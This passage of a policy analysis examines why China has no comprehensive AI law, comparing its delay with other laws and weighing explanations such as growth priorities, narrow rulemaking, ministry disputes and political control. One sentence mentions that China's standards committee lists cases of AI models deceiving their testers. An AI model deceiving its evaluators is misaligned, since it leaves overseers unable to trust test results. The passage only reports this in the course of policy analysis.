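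By contrast, it is hard to tell whether anyone is checking for frontier risks. MiniMax's block on writing viruses is the company's own measure. The police advice to detect high-risk requests could cover requests for help with a weapon, but the bureau did not specify which requests it meant. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that by July the authorities had begun building a benchmark for the safety of AI models, addressing concerns that include data leaks and false answers. Building a benchmark is not enforcement, though it could help inspectors later.

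Chinese developers have published few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. These figures cover only what companies disclosed, and they may have tested far more models in private. Companies also do not have to publish the safety assessments they give officials when they file a chatbot.

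Regulators could also be doing more than they publish. The CAC doesn't announce failed filings or the questions its testers ask, and officials often prefer a private meeting to a public penalty. For example, they may have asked a developer to fix or delay a model because it was too good at hacking. That would be real supervision, and secrecy might be wise until the problem was fixed. But other developers would not learn what the limit was, and the CAC's next tester might set a different one.

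## Competing explanations of the gap

The State Council first listed an Artificial Intelligence Law in June 2023, and three and a half years later no official draft is public. There are five main explanations. China's leaders may rank growth and rivalry with the United States above safety, or they may be deliberately writing narrow rules first. Ministries may disagree about who should be in charge. The leaders may mainly want political control, which existing rules already give them. Or they may be sincerely worried about frontier risk, but too recently to have produced a law. The gap needs less explanation if delays of this length are common in China.

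### How long comparable laws took

| Law | Start of planning or drafting | First reading | Passed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | September 2018, five-year plan | June 2020 | June 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Personal Information Protection Law | September 2018, five-year plan | October 2020 | August 2021 | 2 years 11 months |
| Private Economy Promotion Law | February 2024, drafting begins | December 2024 | April 2025 | 1 year 2 months |
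| Financial Stability Law | April 2022, central bank's draft | December 2022 | Not yet | 4 years 8 months so far |
| Telecommunications Law | 1980, first draft | None | Not yet | 46 years so far |
| AI law | June 2023, State Council's plan | None | Not yet | 3 years 6 months so far |

An AI law is late compared with the two data laws, which are the most similar to it. But the data laws started from a better position, since both were in the top category of the 2018 five-year legislative plan. The starting dates are also somewhat arbitrary. Scholars had drafted a privacy law in 2005, and the 2018 plan already listed AI as a subject for research, according to NPC Observer's analysis of the plan that replaced it.

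The Private Economy Promotion Law, which protects private companies, shows how quickly China can legislate. It was not among the 130 projects in the five-year legislative plan of 2023. Drafting began in February 2024, the Third Plenum called for the law by name that July, and the NPC Standing Committee listed it first among the new laws in its 2025 plan.

A bill can also stall after it reaches the legislature. The central bank released its draft of the Financial Stability Law in April 2022, and the legislature published a second draft in June 2024, according to Caixin's *New Law to Give Communist Party Bigger Say* (2024). By early 2026 some people expected the legislature to shelve the bill because a broader finance law partly overlapped with it. Caixin's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026) reported that a legislative spokesperson had ruled this out, and NPC Observer (2026)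 expected the bill to return in June. The bill did not pass in June (Xinhua, *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session*, 2026), in August (Xinhua, *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister*, 2026) or in November.

The Telecommunications Law is the extreme case. Chai and Li's *Legislative outlook for the Telecom Law* dates the law's first draft to 1980 and notes that it appeared in the legislature's plans in 2006 and 2014. The State Council put the law on its 2010 agenda, with the industry ministry as drafter. Marbridge Daily's *Rumor* (2010) relayed a report that the ministry had submitted a draft. It also cited a professor who predicted that deliberations could start within three months. The law is now a preparatory project in the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan, listed in the same paragraph as AI.

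In the meantime, the State Council regulated telecommunications. In 2000 it adopted regulations that gave the industry its main legal framework and confirmed the powers of the ministry in charge, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Parliament approves landmark telecoms bill*, whose headline wrongly credits parliament. China built the world's largest mobile network without a telecommunications statute. The State Council could do something similar for AI, because its regulations, unlike the CAC's departmental rules, can create a licence where no statute exists.

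### The odds for a bill like this one

Five hand-picked laws show the range of possible delays but not how common each is. NPC Observer's figures are a better guide to frequency. The previous two legislatures reviewed about 75% of the Category I projects in their five-year plans and about 25% of the Category II projects. A review is only a reading, so fewer became law. The AI law has never had a numbered place in either category, so the lower figure is probably the fairer comparison. By that measure, a bill in its position would usually finish a five-year term without a first reading.

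The government's workload also suggests this explanation. At a 2026 briefing carried by the Global Times website, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, told reporters that the State Council had submitted 60 bills to the legislature during the previous five-year plan, or 12 a year. The State Council's 2023 plan had 51 bills on its two lists, so at that rate it would have needed more than four years to submit them all, even if no others were added.

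Having a draft seems to matter more than a bill's official rank. NPC Observer identified 17 projects that moved up from Category II to Category I in 2023, and 13 of them had already been through public comment. Bills with a completed draft can even advance after being dropped from a plan. The Antarctic law was dropped from the five-year plan that year, although a legislative committee had reported that its draft was complete. It passed on 6 November 2026. A revision of the law on urban real estate, which also had an initial draft, was dropped at the same time, and the legislature scheduled it for a first reading in 2026.

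A bill usually moves quickly once it reaches the State Council's top tier. The law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026) found that of 16 bills due for submission in 2025, only four were still pending when the next plan came out. One of the four, the revised Water Law, has since passed. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the law against cross-border corruption had its first reading on 25 August 2026. It passed ten weeks later.

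The AI law's delay is therefore of ordinary length. The lack of any public text is a worse sign for its prospects, because most bills that advanced had one.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, and one official could believe several of them. But they lead to different expectations about when a law would come, what it would contain and whom regulators would punish in the meantime.

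| Explanation | Timing | Content of rules and any future law | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and rivalry come first | A demanding law waits while China is trying to catch up | Support for industry, wide exemptions, few duties on developers | Light on large developers |
| Narrow rules are a method | Narrow rules keep coming and a general law comes last | A short framework for questions common to all AI | By existing regulators, as each rule takes effect |
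| Ministries disagree | No named drafter; texts that cost no agency anything pass quickly | Agencies keep their own fields | Overlapping inspections and unclear guidance |
| *Anquan* mainly means political control | Little urgency, because content rules work | Censorship, real names and traceable posts | Strictest on content |
| Concern about frontier risk is recent | Speeches and guidance first, binding rules a few years later | Tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports | Little at first, then more |

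### Growth and rivalry with the United States

In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He notes its military metaphors and references to "fierce international competition", and finds its approach strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments want to speed up AI's development and spread, and both favour open-source models despite the safety risks.

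The shortage of advanced chips strengthens this argument. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in the same forum that American export controls are pushing China to get more output from the hardware it already has. Serious safety testing uses computing power and engineers' time, so a law requiring it would burden Chinese companies more than American ones with plenty of chips. Wang Hongyu explicitly gave priority to development in 2024, warning that "not developing" is the greatest lack of *anquan*. Zhi Zhenfeng, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences scholar who set out conditions for a general law, told Legal Daily that legislators should give prominence to encouraging innovation and remove the institutional obstacles to AI's development.

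Much of the record fits this explanation. The State Council demoted the AI law in the same year that it set targets for adopting AI, and the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI puts no duties on companies. In 2026, regulators mostly penalised people who posted content, whereas they gave developers advice.

But a government that wants growth can also pass laws quickly. The Private Economy Promotion Law took only 14 months because leaders wanted to reassure entrepreneurs, and an AI law could similarly offer companies data, computing power and limited liability. Hangzhou has already drafted a local ordinance of this kind. The priority on growth therefore better explains why China has no demanding AI law than why it has no AI law at all.

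The timing also fits poorly with rivalry as an explanation. American export controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, eight months before the State Council listed the AI law in its legislative plan, so rivalry was already intense when officials decided they wanted a statute.

### Narrow rules as a deliberate method

Chinese officials call their preferred kind of legislation *xiaokuailing*, meaning "small, fast, flexible". Wu Zeng described it as a way for the government to respond quickly, and in the same briefing promised to speed up research on comprehensive AI legislation. Officials who use the method see no contradiction between passing small laws and working on a comprehensive one. The State Council issued or revised administrative regulations 165 times in the five years in which it submitted 60 bills, so the government normally relies on lower-ranking rules rather than statutes.

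Zhi gave Legal Daily three reasons to begin with narrow rules:

- China has used them often, and they solve practical problems.
- AI has very different uses in different industries, and a law that tried to cover them all might contain only vague principles.
- Court cases, local laws and trials can supply evidence for a later national law.

The third reason has official support. In October 2026, *AI立法地方探路*, an article in Xinhua's news magazine *Liaowang*, described local AI legislation as scouting the way for more forward-looking safety rules. Dai Xin of Peking University said in the Legal Daily interview that China could regulate AI with tools it already uses for social media, online games and e-commerce. The CAC did this when it extended its algorithm registry to chatbots.

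Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California offers the most developed version of the argument, in the DigiChina forum. She argues that the state uses law in opposite ways, depending on the technology. Where companies can go ahead without new rules, as with chatbots, regulators wait, often until problems are "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". Where a technology needs legal permission to leave the laboratory, the government acts first and allows limited trials. Her main example is driverless cars. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones.

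If Zhang is right, the legislature should revise road traffic law before it passes a general AI law, because fully driverless cars can't spread until traffic law changes. The legislature has since followed that order. In August 2026 lawmakers reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, Xinhua reported, while the general law still had no draft. The CAC's rules on labelling and on chatbot companions also fit Zhang's argument, since each deals with a harm that people could already see.

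The method has a serious weakness with frontier risk. Waiting for a visible problem is reasonable when regulators can undo the damage, as with a misleading advertisement, but it is too late to act if the first visible problem is an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Zhang acknowledges a different drawback, that regulators who wait may then overreact and frighten investors, as in China's earlier crackdown on internet companies.

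The method also does not explain why there is no narrow rule on severe risks. Zhi told Legal Daily that the new article in the Cybersecurity Law gives trustworthy and controllable AI a solid legal basis, but nobody has yet used the article to make developers test their strongest models.

It is also hard to reconcile the idea that China planned this order from the beginning with the fact that the State Council listed a comprehensive law in 2023, before its rules on chatbots had taken effect. Wang Hongyu set out the staged approach a year later. Officials may have adopted it partly because the comprehensive law proved difficult.

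### Ministries that would lose or gain powers

A comprehensive law would have to settle which agency is responsible for AI, and several could lose authority they now hold. The CAC runs a filing procedure, the industry ministry sets standards, and the police carry out inspections. Mingli Shi raised this problem when commenting on the National AI Office proposed in the Model Law.

No official has publicly described a dispute over the AI law, so the evidence is circumstantial. The government has never publicly named a drafter for it, while the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI, which took no powers from any agency, passed within about seven weeks. In 2026, companies received unclear advice on whether an app built on a filed model needs its own safety assessment, as one would expect if agencies regulated the same field without a clear division of responsibilities.

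The Financial Stability Law shows how such questions can hold up a bill. When lawmakers first reviewed it, it was meant partly to clarify who is responsible for handling financial risks, which had been ambiguous, according to China Daily (2022). A few months later the Party reorganised financial regulation and replaced a State Council committee with a Central Financial Commission of its own. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright attributes the bill's subsequent delay to this reorganisation. Caixin reported that the second draft gave the Party a larger role.

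An AI law could follow the same course, with the leaders deciding who is in charge before the drafters write that decision into the law. If the leaders again preferred a Party body, the CAC would be well placed, since it already serves a Party commission under Xi. However, it was the planning agency that promised faster work on the law in the second half of 2026.

Involving many agencies does not always delay a law. More than a dozen central bodies, led by the justice ministry and the planning agency, drafted the Private Economy Promotion Law within a year. The Party had given them a clear order, and few agencies stood to lose much from the law. A dispute can therefore delay the AI law only as long as the top leaders leave it unresolved. If ministries are blocking the AI law, the leaders have so far not considered it important enough to overrule them, or have not been able to decide between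 them.

### *Anquan* as political control

One explanation is that the gap between directive and law is mostly an illusion. On this view, when Xi asks for *anquan* (safety or security), he mainly wants AI that does not threaten the Party, and existing controls already give him that. Chatbots have to pass a test of their political answers before launch, platforms delete what gets through, and police pursue people who spread rumours, so a new statute would add little.

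Nie (2026), *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, describes the kind of law this explanation predicts. The Ministry of Public Security has drafted a Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law that would ban some privacy tools for what they can do, regardless of the user's intent, extend real-name registration to network infrastructure, and put the discovery of software vulnerabilities under state control. Nie sees a shift from policing crimes after they happen to preventing them by removing anonymity. The ministry has made its draft public, but nobody has produced an official draft of an AI law.

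The content of the filing standard and the pattern of enforcement also fit this explanation, as does the September 2026 article in which the minister of state security put threats to political security first among the dangers of AI.

Some of the record is hard to explain if China's leaders care only about political content. Police inspecting AI companies in 2026 criticised them for concentrating on their models' output and neglecting how they handle data. The CAC wrote rules on emotional dependence, a harm with little connection to the Party's survival. Xi has asked for measures against loss of control of AI, and the national cybersecurity standards committee lists cases of models deceiving their testers.

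Another problem with the claim that existing rules are enough is that Chinese leaders tend to put security into statutes even where they already have wide powers. Shen Chunyao, who heads the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, counted more than 40 laws related to national security among the 306 then in force, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Shen Chunyao on the Future of China's National Security Legislative System*. The police probably would not have drafted a new cybercrime law if they thought their current powers were sufficient. But the NPC Standing Committee did not name that bill in its plan for 2026, so a law that strengthens control does not automatically get priority.

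Political control is a much better explanation for what regulators check than for why China has no comprehensive AI law, because leaders who wanted more control could write it into such a law as easily as into a cybercrime law.

### A real concern that has not had time to become law

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment have recorded growing concern about frontier risk in official Chinese documents, as have Concordia AI's newsletters. If they are right, officials have taken it seriously for only two or three years, so it is too early to expect a law.

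The order of events mostly supports this explanation. Each edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026 treated loss of control more seriously, and Xi raised the subject twice in 2026. The data laws passed almost three years after they entered a five-year plan, so a statute on frontier risk in 2029 would not be slow by Chinese standards.

A departmental rule takes much less time, though. The CAC published its draft labelling rules in September 2024 and the final version six months later. If it had started on a rule about dangerous capabilities when the second framework came out in September 2025, it could have finished by spring 2026. It has not published a draft. Officials may lack tests they trust, but a duty to report serious incidents would not depend on perfect ones.

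In 2025 the filing standard lost its only sentence on frontier risk, which is the strongest evidence that concern has not grown steadily. Officials seem worried enough about frontier risk to write about it in a voluntary framework, but not yet enough to delay a product because of it.

### The demotion of 2025 and the return of 2026

An adequate explanation has to account for why the AI law was demoted in 2025 and why it returned in 2026 as a promise of comprehensive legislation.

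Growth and rivalry with the United States fit the demotion well but not the return, because the rivalry had not eased by 2026. A recent concern about frontier risk fits the return but gives no reason to expect the demotion, which came just after Xi had asked for faster work on AI laws. Political control explains neither change, since the content rules stayed in place throughout.

The narrow method can explain both if officials decided in 2025 to concentrate on particular problems and concluded a year later that they had learned enough to begin on a general law, which is what they say happened. This explanation's weakness is that it could fit almost any sequence of events, because officials decide for themselves when conditions are ripe.

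A dispute between ministries can explain the bill's demotion, because the State Council would have good reason to remove a bill the ministries could not agree on. It can explain the bill's return only if someone in the top leadership then settled the dispute or ordered a new attempt. In that case, a plan should soon list a drafter. If the 2027 plans again include a promise of faster work but no drafter, the dispute has probably not been settled.

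The most likely explanation combines several of these. Officials began with a general ambition to pass an AI law, found that it raised hard questions about who would regulate and how much of a burden to place on companies, and turned to narrower rules they could pass without settling those questions. Pressure for growth made this choice easier. This is a guess, but officials would have needed less foresight than if they had followed a fixed plan, and less cynicism than if they had never meant to write the law.

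### What a missing statute can reveal

The missing law is weak evidence that China's leaders do not care about AI safety, because China also lacks laws on other subjects they care about. It has no Financial Stability Law, though its leaders plainly care about financial crises. It also has no law to promote the cultural industry, though its leaders are still interested in culture and the Party's Fourth Plenum called for such a law in 2014. Officials released two drafts for comment in 2019, but according to NPC Observer the legislature moved the bill down from Category I to Category II in 2023, and the 2026 plan does not include it. A request by name from the Party leadership evidently helps a bill but does not guarantee that it will pass.

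Passing a comprehensive AI law would not prove much either. The law could consist mainly of promises by the state, like the article in the Cybersecurity Law, and give developers no new duties.

Steps that do not need a statute are more informative. The CAC could ask companies to include questions about weapons and cyberattacks in the filing tests. The standards committee could restore the sentence it dropped. The State Council could name a drafter for the law, as it does every year for other bills. None of these needs a vote in the legislature, so slow lawmaking is not a good explanation for their absence. They take political will and some technical skill, though, and officials may be doing part of this work in private.

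### The comparison with the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute either, so critics who treat the lack of one as evidence that China neglects safety should draw the same conclusion about America. In some respects China has gone further, because a company must pass an official test before offering a new chatbot to the Chinese public, and American federal law has no such requirement.

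The usual reply is that China and the United States make laws differently. An American bill must pass two chambers and get past a president, and can fail even if most politicians want it. In China, the Party's leaders approve the legislative plans, and the Standing Committee passes nearly everything that reaches a final vote. Zhang argues that a hierarchical system can align legislation, official approvals and local experiments more quickly once its leaders decide that a sector is strategic. The failure to pass a law is therefore better evidence of leaders' priorities in China than in the United States.

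The reply is partly right. The Financial Stability Law shows that Chinese leaders can also go more than four years without getting a law they say they want, so the systems differ in degree. A better reply is that Chinese leaders set the standard themselves when they called for AI laws, and whether they have met it does not depend on what any other country has done.

Comparing specific duties says more about safety policy than counting national statutes. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. China has no such duty at any level of government, and its filing system does not cover those models. California, however, does not test chatbots before launch.
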